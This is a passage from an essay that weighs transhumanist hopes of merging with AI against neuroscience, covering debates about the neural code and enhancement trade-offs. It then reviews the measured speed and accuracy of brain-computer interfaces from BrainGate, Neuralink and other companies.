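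The reply points out that people already build military drones to kill because they are afraid of one another. Human worries are therefore helping to create the dangerous robots that Saenz dismissed as products of worry. The reply also finds no basis for his confidence that people could walk away from Armageddon. His remark about becoming part of an all-consuming machine may be the most revealing, because he meant as a consolation what people who value human beings roughly as they are fear.

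Torres makes the same connection in the July 2026 article for The Nation. As Torres reads him, Altman thinks that either a superintelligence will get rid of humanity or people will survive by becoming digital themselves. Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading after his death. Torres argues that uploaded minds would have no bodies, wouldn't age, and could share memories until the boundaries between individuals broke down. They would be a new species of "digital posthumans", so humanity would not survive the merge.

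Torres also expects the rich to reserve uploading for themselves. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the other one, that uploading is a way to stop being human. If that is true, the people left out haven't missed anything, and if only billionaires upload, humanity goes on without them. The two complaints are more compatible if the uploaded minds end up ruling everyone else, which is the tyranny Agar worries about.

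Treating both outcomes as the end of humanity also hides a large moral difference. Billions of people may die against their will in a robot apocalypse, whereas nobody has to die in a voluntary and gradual merge, and people who refuse it can live out their lives. Leo XIV can regret both outcomes, but he would surely not regret them equally. The difference shrinks if refusing isn't a real option. Fukuyama asks whether anyone can hold back once some people move ahead, and Altman and Musk presented merging as a condition of survival.

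Some humanists propose an alternative ideal as well as raising objections. In *Slouching toward New Humanism*, Contini and Osmanaj (2023) call for a humanism that stresses solidarity and mutual respect and doesn't aim to build an "enhanced man". They also reject the old picture of man as the sovereign of nature, which they blame for harming people and their environment.

Others think that the humans whom humanists want to protect never existed. Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, presents the view of the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles that people have always depended on other things for their lives and thoughts, from the bacteria in their gut to the computers that now run their transport and markets. He adds the claim of Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, that "we are already in the Singularity", since the fusion of humans and machines is a gradual process with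 no sudden threshold. (This is a much weaker sense of the word than Vinge's.)

Hayles is right that nobody thinks or lives alone, but depending on something is different from being redesigned by it. People who depend on the power grid can still refuse brain surgery. Hayles doesn't draw the transhumanists' conclusion either. In a 1999 passage that Schmitz quotes, she hoped for a posthumanism that "recognizes and celebrates finitude", without fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality.

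## Brain researchers who doubt the premises

Humanist critics mostly assume that engineers could remake the human brain and argue that they shouldn't. Many brain researchers doubt this assumption. They think people like Kurzweil and Musk overestimate how much anyone knows about how brains work, and a few doubt that machines will ever match a brain. It matters which premise a researcher doubts, because an argument against memory implants may not apply to AI.

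### How brain cells carry a message

John Horgan, the science journalist who attacked Koch's plan for brain implants, had been making his case for years. Researchers in Brooklyn had steered rats through an obstacle course by stimulating their brains. Newspapers were predicting mind control, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had predicted that implants would allow "thought-activated Google searches" by 2020. For an article in Discover magazine, Horgan (2004) asked neuroscientists how realistic these predictions were, and many answered that nobody had worked out the neural code.

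Nerve cells send signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and researchers disagree about how the spikes carry information. The oldest account, which goes back to the British physiologist Edgar Adrian, holds that only the firing rate matters. A stronger stimulus makes the cell fire more often, up to about 200 times a second. Other researchers think the gaps between spikes also carry information. Still others emphasize the joint activity of many cells, which may fire at exactly the same time when a person picks out one voice at a noisy party.

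Suppose two brain cells help to store a memory, and we split a tenth of a second into ten slots, in each of which a cell either fires or doesn't. While the person is learning, both cells fire in slots 1, 2, 6 and 9. An implant then tries to restore the memory by making one cell fire in slots 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the other in slots 2, 4, 6 and 8. If only the firing rate matters, this is a perfect copy, because each cell still fires four times. If timing matters, the implant has given each cell the wrong pattern out of the 210 in which it could fire four times. If the cells have to fire together, the implant has failed completely, because they never do.

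An implant that reproduced every spike exactly would be right on all three accounts. But Zimmer explained in *Can You Live Forever?*, around 2010, that stimulating electrodes excite whatever cells are nearby, and recording electrodes pick up a tiny part of the brain's activity. Devices have improved since, but none comes close to controlling every cell involved in a memory. Exact copying would also help only with something the same brain had already done. A person who wants an implant to teach them Portuguese has no earlier pattern to copy, so engineers would need to know the code to compose one.

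The researchers Horgan interviewed disagreed about what that code is. Ted Berger, who designs memory chips at the University of Southern California, told Horgan that the evidence for a code based on timing, which he had found in slices of rat hippocampus, was "indisputable". Walter Freeman of Berkeley thought spikes were only "errand boys" that deliver raw sensations, and that thinking depends on the electric and magnetic fields rippling through the brain. Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found a cell in one patient that fired only in response to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton. If a handful of cells can carry a meaning like that, engineers will have to find them among billions.

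Even a complete theory of the neural code might not reveal what a pattern means to a particular person. Bruce McNaughton of the University of Arizona recorded cells in the hippocampus of rats as they ran through a maze. Once a rat knew the maze, its cells fired in the same pattern on every run, and the pattern often returned while it slept. But other rats had different patterns for the same maze, and a rat's own pattern changed if the maze was in a different room. McNaughton concluded that a dictionary of human memories would work for one person at best. Researchers would have to record all her neurons for years, along with all her actions and reported thoughts, and keep revising the dictionary. He didn't expect this to happen in the 21st or 22nd century.

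The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman based a theory of the brain on such differences. He argued that experience strengthens some groups of neurons over others, and that these groups differ from one brain to the next. If he and McNaughton are right, the instant downloads that Koch imagined face a serious obstacle, because a file that taught one person Portuguese would be useless to another.

### Whether engineers need the code

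The cochlear implant is the best evidence that implants often don't need to reproduce the brain's own signals exactly. When it came into use in the 1980s, many neuroscientists expected it to work badly because each electrode stimulates many cells at once. But some deaf people could soon hold conversations by telephone, since their brains had learned to interpret the unfamiliar signals. Berger expected the brain to adapt to his memory chips in the same way, so he thought the model of a memory cell would "just have to be close".

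Duecker, de Graaf and Sack (2014) argue in *Thinking caps for everyone?* that scientists who stimulate the brain through the skull to study it need to know why this improves performance, but people who only want the improvement may not need to. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

Engineers have also done well at reading signals out of the brain. Horgan found that implants for paralysed people were slow and unreliable in 2004. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) reports that AI-assisted decoders have since taken some patients from spelling letter by letter to conversational speech. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh called the brain's code "a moving target", because monkeys used entirely different signals to control a robot arm when their own arms were tied down. Such changes make decoding harder but haven't prevented these advances,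 because a decoder can learn the new signals.

In these successes, though, the person supplies the meaning. The patient knows what she wants to say, and the deaf listener already has a brain that can learn to understand speech. Berger's chips would imitate how a piece of hippocampus turns inputs into outputs, so a chip might restore the ability to form memories without containing any. He admitted that the chips wouldn't identify anyone's memory of their grandmother.

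The experiment in which one rat's brain signals helped another with a memory task is at most weak evidence against McNaughton. The rats only had to remember which of two levers they had seen, so the signal needed to convey very little. The result shows that brains have enough in common to share a simple cue, but sharing a language would take far more.

### Evolution and the price of enhancement

Kurzweil's case for enlarging the neocortex relies on what its growth did for our ancestors. *Messing with the mind* (Saniotis, Henneberg and colleagues, 2014) disputes this account of evolution. It argues that the brain did not evolve "by adding defined units for more complex functions" but improved through changes in the chemicals that regulate its cells. The volume of the braincase tripled in about three million years, from 450 to 1,350 millilitres, but bodies grew too. Among people today, brain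 size explains at most about 10% of the differences in intelligence.

Saniotis and colleagues' argument about size is only partly convincing. They compare the brain's width with the body's height, which makes the brain's growth look modest, because tripling a brain's volume makes it only about 44% wider. Volume is a better guide to how many cells fit inside, although larger brains usually pack their cells less densely. Differences among living people are also weak evidence of what a threefold increase did. But Kurzweil's argument requires added units to work like the existing ones, and Saniotis and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they would. Complex thought uses networks spread across the cortex, so there is no obvious place to add an extra module.

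They thought that drugs might work better than electronics, since brain cells mostly pass signals to one another chemically, but they warned that strong synthetic drugs could push the brain beyond what it had adapted to. Their conclusion that interfaces and drugs "are not going to produce" augmented brains goes too far. They infer it from how little anyone understands about the brain's evolution, which justifies caution but doesn't show that augmentation will fail.

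A related argument is that evolution made the brain a set of compromises, so a gain in one ability must bring a loss in another. Anna-Katharine Brem and colleagues made this idea precise by asking whether brain stimulation might be a zero-sum game, in which gains and losses always cancel out. Luber's *Neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation is not a net zero-sum proposition* (2014) answered them in the Frontiers collection, two months before Saniotis and colleagues published their own case.

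Luber accepted that some experiments fit the zero-sum view. In one, magnetic pulses dampened activity on one side of the brain, and volunteers got better at spotting small rectangles on that side and worse on the other. In another, pulses disrupted an area that processes motion, and people found a target faster if its motion didn't matter but more slowly if it did. Luber and a colleague had reviewed 62 studies that reported gains from magnetic stimulation, and in 26 of them the gain seemed to come from weakening a competing process.

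But weakening a process doesn't always impair something useful. People who search for an x with an unusual tilt are slow at first because they automatically see every item as an ordinary x. Stimulation suppressed this habit and made them faster immediately, and any loss is hard to identify. In the remaining studies, Luber thought the stimulation had added to the brain's resources for the task.

He explained the difference with a standard model of decisions, in which evidence builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes people faster but more careless. With one set of invented values, halving the threshold cuts the average decision from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds and raises errors from 12% to 27%. But if the threshold stays the same and the brain extracts evidence from the same noisy signal twice as fast, people become both faster and more accurate, with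 the average decision taking 0.48 seconds and errors falling to 2%.

Brains also improve themselves all the time. A learner needs full attention to steer a car, while an experienced driver can steer and talk. This example is enough to refute a strict zero-sum rule. Luber thinks stimulation could speed up this kind of learning.

Research has not shown that enhancing one mental ability leaves the others intact. *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement*, a 2022 review, notes that most studies test only one or two tasks, so researchers would probably miss a loss elsewhere. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) argues that gains are likely to bring losses because processes in the brain compete, although its evidence is a few selected examples. There may also be a limit to how far an ability can be enhanced. In *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, Krause, Dresler and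 colleagues (2019) stimulated the brain of the world champion in mental calculation and found no improvement over a sham treatment. A single case can't establish such a limit, but some theories predict one.

An enhancement with drawbacks can still be worthwhile. Bostrom and Sandberg have argued that a brain that burned more energy endangered people who were short of food, but that many people today would be glad to burn more. Nobody can estimate the drawbacks of "total and instant memory", because Luber's evidence concerns small gains on laboratory tasks.

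### Telepathy, uploading and patients

Some researchers object less to the forecasts than to the harm they might do. Late in 2025 Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, complained that transhumanist ideas were distorting the scientific debate about neurotechnology. Maruccia reports in *Transhumanism "bullshit" is hindering legit neurotech research, experts warn* that the McGill neurobiologist Michael Hendricks considers Neuralink's engineering legitimate but faults Musk for talking about "telepathy and stuff". Ienca and Hendricks both think uploading someone's memories into a robot is impossible. Kristen Mathews, a lawyer who works on the privacy of brain data, worries that a single accident with an implant could lead legislators to severely restrict medical research.

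The word "telepathy" has confused people. Musk named Neuralink's implant Telepathy, and when Noland Arbaugh used one to play chess by moving a cursor, headlines said he was "demonstrating telepathy", as Aeon's *For over a century telepathy has been just around the corner* recalls. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says more generally that popular interest in neuroscience "vastly exceeds" scientific understanding and produces overhyped claims. The Sociable quotes the 2026 edition as calling mind-reading implants "still more the realm of science fiction".

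It is less clear that the hype has held medicine back. Annual venture capital for neurotechnology rose from 293 million dollars to 2.3 billion in a decade, according to Mint's *From Musk to Meta*. Grand promises probably attracted some of that money, and companies spend part of it on devices for patients. Mathews's claim about a backlash is sensible, but it is a prediction. Damage to patients' hopes is more plausible, and some of the scientists Zimmer consulted already thought that talk of the Singularity recklessly gave patients false hope.

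Ienca doesn't dismiss all enhancement. In the Mint article he points to studies in which stimulating the brain through the skull slightly improved concentration and memory. He objects to people who treat such small gains as a step towards immortality.

### Is the brain computable?

Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University has done more than most people to connect brains to machines. Miles, the executive editor of Noema, credits him with a brain-controlled exoskeleton in which a paraplegic man took the opening kick at the 2014 World Cup, and with linking monkeys' brains so they could do tasks together. Nicolelis expects people to assimilate more and more machines. But *The brain is not computable* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2013) quotes him as calling the Singularity "a bunch of hot air" because he believes no engineering can reproduce the brain.

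Alan Turing described an idealised machine that follows fixed rules and never runs out of memory, and he proved that it can't solve some problems. These problems are "not computable", and no digital computer can solve them, however fast it is. Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue in their book *The Relativistic Brain* that the brain's workings are not computable. According to Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, they distinguish organisms from mechanisms, appeal to a "Gödelian" kind of information that computers can't handle, and offer 23 predictions that could prove them wrong.

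These researchers deserve credit for offering predictions, but their argument requires a process in the brain that no computer can approximate well enough, and nobody has shown that one exists. Constant change isn't enough, and neither is the extreme sensitivity to small influences that Freeman saw in the brain's fields. The weather has both, and computers can simulate it. Simulations can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can produce realistic weather.

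The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the burden of proof lies with people like Nicolelis. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) grants that believers in the Singularity may have their dates wildly wrong, but he calls them "the scientific conservatives" about what physics ultimately allows. They accept the ordinary view that the mind is the product of a physical brain, and they draw the logical conclusion. If the brain is a "meat computer", then it should be possible, with good enough technology, to copy its program onto another machine. Aaronson thinks anyone who says this is impossible should be able to name the physical fact that prevents it.

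Aaronson considers whether quantum mechanics could prevent a brain from being copied. No one can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If the brain magnifies tiny quantum events until they affect decisions, a scanner might be unable to copy a living brain accurately without destroying it. Aaronson doubts this himself and claims only that experiments could refute it. Even if it were true, it would rule out exact copies of particular people, but engineers could still build a different machine that thinks.

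His remark is a good answer to Nicolelis, but it doesn't rebut McNaughton, who could agree that physics allows a dictionary of memories and still expect it to take centuries.

### Which doubts apply to AI

In *Artificial brains are imminent not*, Horgan also uses the neural code as an argument against AI. He reasoned that scientists had no idea how brains encode information, so there was no reason yet to believe that artificial brains would save or destroy us. This is a fair doubt about whole brain emulation, but as a doubt about AI it has aged as badly as Good's belief that AI would first require a theory of the brain or of human thought.

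A 2018 essay from USC dismisses the Singularity as a nightmare of industrialists and philosophers "who don't actually work in neuroscience". But Koch and Kennedy do work in neuroscience, and expertise in neurons gives nobody special authority on machines that don't need neurons. The essay also accuses forecasters of choosing dates so distant that they expect to be dead or retired by then, but this hardly fits Kurzweil's forecast of 2029.

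The evolutionary argument doesn't apply to AI, since software has no brain chemistry to upset. Nicolelis's claim would apply only if great intelligence required whatever he thinks computers can't reproduce. The AI in Yudkowsky's argument has to outplan people, which it could do without thinking as they do.

The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns and his colleagues had modelled the connections among 1,000 regions of the human brain. When Zimmer asked him about uploading a person's mind, Sporns said, "This is not going to happen." But he thought models like his could reveal general laws of thinking networks, and that engineers would use those laws to build machines with mental processes like ours. Gary Marcus also told Zimmer to expect machines "cleverer than we are", and he wanted people to start planning for them. If Sporns is right, such machines will be built, but people who hope to escape dangerous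 AI by uploading themselves won't be able to.

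## What brain implants can do, and how much information they carry

Nobody has worked out the neural code, but several dozen people with paralysis already use brain implants to talk or control computers. The implants pick up the commands that the brain sends to muscles, and a decoder can learn to recognise those commands from examples.

### From an attempted word to a printed one

The best-documented user is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) follows him for nearly two years. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. He could still move his eyes and, a little, his neck, but only practised listeners could understand his speech. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls the muscles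 used in speech. Wires run from the grids to sockets fixed to his skull, and cables connect the sockets to four computers on a cart.

Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second, so 256 electrodes make nearly 7.7 million measurements a second. Software filters out the slow waves and counts a spike whenever the voltage drops past a threshold of 4.5 times that electrode's usual fluctuations. It also measures the overall strength of the fast signal. Every 20 milliseconds, the software produces these two numbers for each electrode, or 512 in all, which engineers call features.

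An artificial neural network then estimates which sound the man is trying to make. Every 80 milliseconds, it assigns a probability to each of the 39 basic sounds of American English and to silence. Card and colleagues trained it on sentences he tried to read aloud from a screen, and later also on everyday sentences he had confirmed as correct.

A language model turns the sounds into words by favouring sequences that people are likely to say. In an invented example, the network gives 55% to "b" and 45% to "p", which makes "bark" slightly more likely than "park". The man has just said "I took the dog to the", and after those words the language model rates "park" fifty times as likely as "bark". The combined odds are 0.45 × 50 to 0.55 × 1, or about 41 to 1 for "park". This corrects many mistakes, but it can also turn a badly decoded sentence into fluent English that he never intended. For example,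 the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" was one he rated only "mostly correct".

The words appear on a screen as he goes. After he finishes a sentence, the system takes about two seconds to finalize the wording and can then read it aloud in a synthetic copy of his old voice. To move a cursor, he imagines moving his hand, and a separate decoder turns signals from the same electrodes into the cursor's speed and direction.

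Decoders go out of date because the electrodes shift slightly and the activity of the cells around them changes. Card and colleagues keep retraining their decoder in the background. Neuralink has tried to find longer-lasting patterns by training a network on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings. According to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), some participants could then cut their calibration from about ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week.

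Most speech implants work only if the person tries to speak. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford also decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, getting at best about 74% of the words right. But nobody has decoded an opinion or a memory that the person hasn't yet put into words.

### Sending signals in

Devices that send signals into the nervous system are older, and the most successful one, the cochlear implant, doesn't touch the brain. Surgeons have fitted more than a million. The implant splits the sound from a microphone into bands of pitch and sends each band to one of about twenty electrodes in the inner ear, which stimulate the auditory nerve. A healthy inner ear does the same job with about 3,500 sensory cells, so the implant's signal is crude. Many users follow speech well in a quiet room but struggle in a noisy one, and they often find music disappointing.

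Researchers produce a sense of touch by stimulating the strip of cortex that normally receives signals from the skin. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues in Pittsburgh tested this in 2021 with a paralysed man who controlled a robot arm through other electrodes in his brain. When the robot's fingers touched something, the stimulation gave him a feeling that seemed to come from his own hand. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. He was the only participant, but the effect was large even though the signal was very simple.

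Restoring vision has proved harder. Stimulating one point in the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had put 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. Over six months she learned to recognise some letters and the edges of objects. Implants in the eye have done better for people whose optic nerve still works. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of 32 people with advanced macular degeneration could read noticeably smaller letters a year after surgeons put a light-sensitive chip under the retina. Neuralink's device for the visual cortex, Blindsight, had not yet been tested in humans when Tom's Hardware published *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6*. Musk says the engineering is ready and the company is waiting for regulators.

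All these implants deliver sensations, which the user then has to interpret. None delivers a fact or a skill, as Koch hoped future implants would. (Experimental memory prostheses have a different aim, which is to help a brain store memories of its own.)

### Counting the bits

Words per minute can't be used to compare a speech implant with a cursor, so researchers convert both to bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose a person picks among *N* equally likely options and the device gets the pick right with probability *P*. Then each choice carries

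*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

bits. The first term is what a perfect choice would carry, and the rest subtracts the cost of errors. The formula assumes that when the device makes a mistake, every wrong option is equally likely.

A paralysed woman might choose among four commands with a decoder that is right 90% of the time. Without errors, each choice would carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the formula's first term. The second term is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or about −0.14, and the third is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/3), or about −0.49, so each choice carries about 1.37 bits. If she makes one choice every two seconds, her information transfer rate is about 0.69 bits per second. Errors in a tenth of her choices remove almost a third of the information, because the computer has no way to identify which choices are wrong. At 25% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, the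 formula gives zero.

A transfer rate depends on the task as well as the device, so a company has some freedom to choose a task that produces an impressive number. Card's participant used his implant to select squares on a screen at 2.90 bits per second with a grid of 196 small squares, but at only 1.67 with 36 larger ones. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he reached 0.80 bits per second on the small squares and 2.59 on the large ones. The implant's rate was therefore more than three times the eye tracker's on the small squares, but clearly lower on the large ones.

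People also confuse the transfer rate with the amount of raw data a device sends. The fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* estimates that Neuralink's implant can transmit data at 100,000 times the 9.51 bits per second that Arbaugh, its first user, achieved with a cursor. Nearly all of that data is the electrical activity that the decoder uses to infer what he wants to do.

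### Speech and typing

Until about 2020, people with implants communicated by moving a cursor or clicking on letters. In 2023, two papers in *Nature* showed that decoding attempted speech could be much faster. Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Sean Metzger and colleagues in San Francisco decoded another woman's, using electrodes on the surface of her brain and a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024, Card's team cut the errors to one word in forty for the man with ALS, but their system was slower.

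Each implant result in the table comes from one person. The speeds for healthy people and for the two 2023 systems are from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 78 | about 25% of words |
| Card's participant, 2024 | about 32 | 2.5% of words |
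| Card's participant, silent speech, copying sentences | 49.7 | 3.5% of words |
| Card's participant, everyday use at home | 56 | 46.7% of sentences not fully right at first |
| Neuralink participant, first week, 2026 (company figure) | 75 | 5.8% |
| Healthy people typing on a smartphone | 36 | |
| Healthy people in conversation | 160 | |

Card and colleagues report 99.2% word accuracy for their newest decoder on sentences copied from a screen, but in everyday use it got only 53.3% of the man's sentences entirely right. Part of the gap arises because one wrong word makes the whole sentence wrong, and his sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word has a 99% chance of being right, the whole sentence has about a 90% chance. At 96.5% per word, his accuracy when he mouthed the words silently, the chance falls to about 68%. The 53.3% is lower still, so the decoder must also do worse on free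 conversation than on prompted sentences, as Card and colleagues acknowledge. He corrected another 12.9% of the sentences himself and rated 26.1% as mostly correct.

He still chose the implant over everything else available to him. He could communicate at 6.3 words a minute by typing with a head-controlled mouse, and at 6.8 by speaking through a trained interpreter. With the implant he produced almost two million words at home, over more than 3,800 hours, and kept a full-time job. But the system takes carers about 20 minutes to set up each day, it plugs into his head, and he can't take it out of the house.

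Text also loses tone and timing. In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues, from the same laboratory at the University of California, Davis, turned brain signals directly into a voice almost without delay, and listeners understood about 60% of the words. In November 2026 the laboratory announced further progress and reported that a former singer with ALS had sung a scale through her implant. The AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) gives a delay of 10 milliseconds and intelligibility of 94%. But the 94% figure comes from a reanalysis, and outside experts told the reporter they still wanted to see real-time tests.

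*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man with a spinal cord injury who couldn't move his fingers but learned to type by attempting 30 different finger movements. He began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110, or about 22 words. The researchers didn't change the decoder's design, and its accuracy stayed about level, so he seems to have improved mainly through practice.

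The 2025 review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found only 15 studies of communication through electrodes inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. With so few cases, someone considering an implant can't yet learn from the literature how well it works for a typical patient.

### What the companies report

Neuralink's wireless implant sits under the scalp and has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. The company counted 21 participants in January 2026. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November the company gave the number as "30+" and announced that American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to apply for approval. The regulators have not approved the implant.

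Neuralink's best-known results are for cursor control. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarizes the company's own posts, reports that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and several Neuralink participants have reached that range. In October 2026 one of them set a company record of 11.32, up from 10.39. That is well above the 2.90 of Card's participant, but as Chip.pl points out, laboratories use different tasks and calculation methods, and Neuralink published the record itself.

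Progress on this measure has been much slower than Musk predicted. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes him in 2024 as expecting to exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". Neuralink's first results were a large improvement on the 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second that three patients at Stanford reached in 2017. But the later increase, from Arbaugh's 9.51 to 11.32, was only 19%, far short of the tenfold increase that even one order of magnitude would require.

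Neuralink's newest work is on speech. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив від Neuralink* reports that the company is aiming for 140 words a minute. The Russian report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) gives the 75 words a minute in the table, but cautions that this is an early result from one participant. If he can sustain that speed, he will beat the 56 words a minute that Card's participant averaged over nineteen months of ordinary life.

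Neuralink's first operation also produced its best-known complication. In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, many of the threads pulled out of his brain, leaving only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working. Engineers recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software. Neuralink also changed its methods before the second operation, after which 39% of the electrodes worked. The company says the signal was better in 18 of the 20 participants who came after Arbaugh. It also says the device has caused no serious harm to anyone, but outsiders can't check this until it publishes the safety data.

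BrainGate, the academic trial that includes Card's participant, has published such data. Daniel Rubin and colleagues reported in 2023 on 14 people who had lived with implants for more than 12,000 days in total. They counted 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. The most common was irritated skin around the socket on the skull, and nobody had an infection inside the skull. This record is reassuring for people who are paralysed, but less so for healthy people who want to type faster.

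Paradromics, an American competitor, advertises a data rate of more than 200 bits per second, "10-20 times higher" than any from BrainGate or Neuralink. The company measured this rate in a benchmark test of its device, and no one in a clinical trial has communicated at that speed. Even if the device can transmit signals that fast, people may not be able to decide what to say quickly enough to use it fully.

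Other groups accept a weaker signal so that surgery is less invasive. Synchron threads its electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull, but its users are mostly limited to simple choices and clicks. Paradromics, a rival, estimates Synchron's rate at only 1 or 2 bits per second. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Precision Neuroscience (2026) announced in October that more than 100 patients had received it. This number isn't comparable with Neuralink's, because many of the recordings took place during operations and the company is still working towards a permanent implant.

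Surface electrodes pick up the combined activity of many cells, so they lose detail but should be less affected when a single cell falls silent, as *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains. Durability matters greatly to patients. One person with late-stage ALS used an implant at home for around seven years, according to the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*.

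China was the first country to approve an implant of this kind for sale, if the website Live in the Future is right. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, made by Neuracle Technology, for adults with injuries to the spinal cord in the neck. The patient thinks about moving a hand, and an air-powered glove moves it. Opening and closing a hand takes very few bits, but it may help a patient more than setting a record for cursor control.

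### Is the connection too slow?

Musk thinks the slow flow of information out of the brain is the main obstacle to merging with AI. The investment firm Social Capital makes the same case by comparing a person to someone who has fibre-optic internet but can reply only through a 1990s dial-up modem. This comparison overstates how fast people can send information. A late-1990s modem could carry up to 56,000 bits per second, while Social Capital's own figure for human output is about 10.

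That figure comes from the paper *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology. One of their examples is a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculated broadly similar rates for people memorizing digits, solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games.

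The senses take in vastly more. In the summary of their argument in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye supplies about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total. (Bostrom's figure of nearly 10 million is for what the retina sends on to the brain after compressing it.)

Zheng and Meister reach the opposite conclusion from Musk. They think the limit is in the brain rather than the fingers, so most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused. They suggest that Musk could use a telephone, since it was designed to carry speech, which already runs at about the speed of thought.

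Their method can be used to estimate what a healthy person would gain. Typing on a smartphone at 36 words a minute conveys about 3 bits per second, and conversation at 160 words a minute conveys about 13. Card's participant, at 56 words a minute, sends about 4.7 bits per second. A perfect speech implant would let someone who types with their thumbs communicate about four times as fast, but so would dictating to the phone, which requires no surgery.

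The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Someone who walks across wet rocks constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and a count of letters or moves includes none of these adjustments. They are right that 10 bits per second is far too low for the brain as a whole. But this doesn't help Musk much, because he wants to send an AI his ideas and decisions, and the AI would have little use for data about his muscle adjustments.

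The number also depends on how one counts. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that people speak at about 39 bits per second in all of them. They measured how predictable each syllable was from the one before it, whereas the figure of one bit per letter takes much more of the preceding text into account. Both numbers are defensible, but even the higher one is millions of times too low to justify talk of a brain with a fibre-optic connection to AI.

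A better argument for Musk concerns mental images. Someone who remembers a face may spend ten minutes describing it to a police artist and still get a poor likeness. An implant that could read the image would make the description unnecessary. Musk could be right about images, but nobody has shown it. Zheng and Meister doubt that mental images contain as much detail as people believe, though their measurements can't settle the question because they cover only what people manage to express. Existing communication implants can't settle it either, because they read commands for speech and movement, which have already passed through whatever bottleneck there is.

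Better AI also makes the speed of the connection less important, because people have to tell an AI less when it is better at guessing what they mean. Neuralink has linked one participant's implant to Grok, the AI system from Musk's company xAI. He thinks "Hey Neuralink", says in his mind what he wants done, and Grok takes over the computer and does it. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this is a prototype and that Neuralink hasn't published how reliably it works. A ten-word request carries only about 50 bits, but it could set off an hour of work.

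### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

The implant let Card's participant communicate eight or nine times as fast as before, but a healthy person speaking through it would talk at about a third of their normal speed. It helped him because his brain could still plan speech and only the route to his muscles had failed. In a healthy person that route works, so the implant has nothing to bypass. Progress in bypassing an injury is weak evidence that the same device can add an ability nobody has had, though Sumner Norman of Merge Labs thinks restoring functions and creating new ones lie on a continuum.

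Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is the closest to an exception. The company says this is better than most able-bodied people can do, but it compares its best participant with average mouse users. People with these implants also practice a lot, in one case up to 17 hours a day. A fair test would give both groups the same training. Implant users might still be faster, because Neuralink is also testing a cursor that jumps straight to the target the person has in mind, which a mouse can't do. That would be a genuine enhancement, and people who play computer games might want it. It would save a fraction of a second per click, but it wouldn't speed up deciding where to click.

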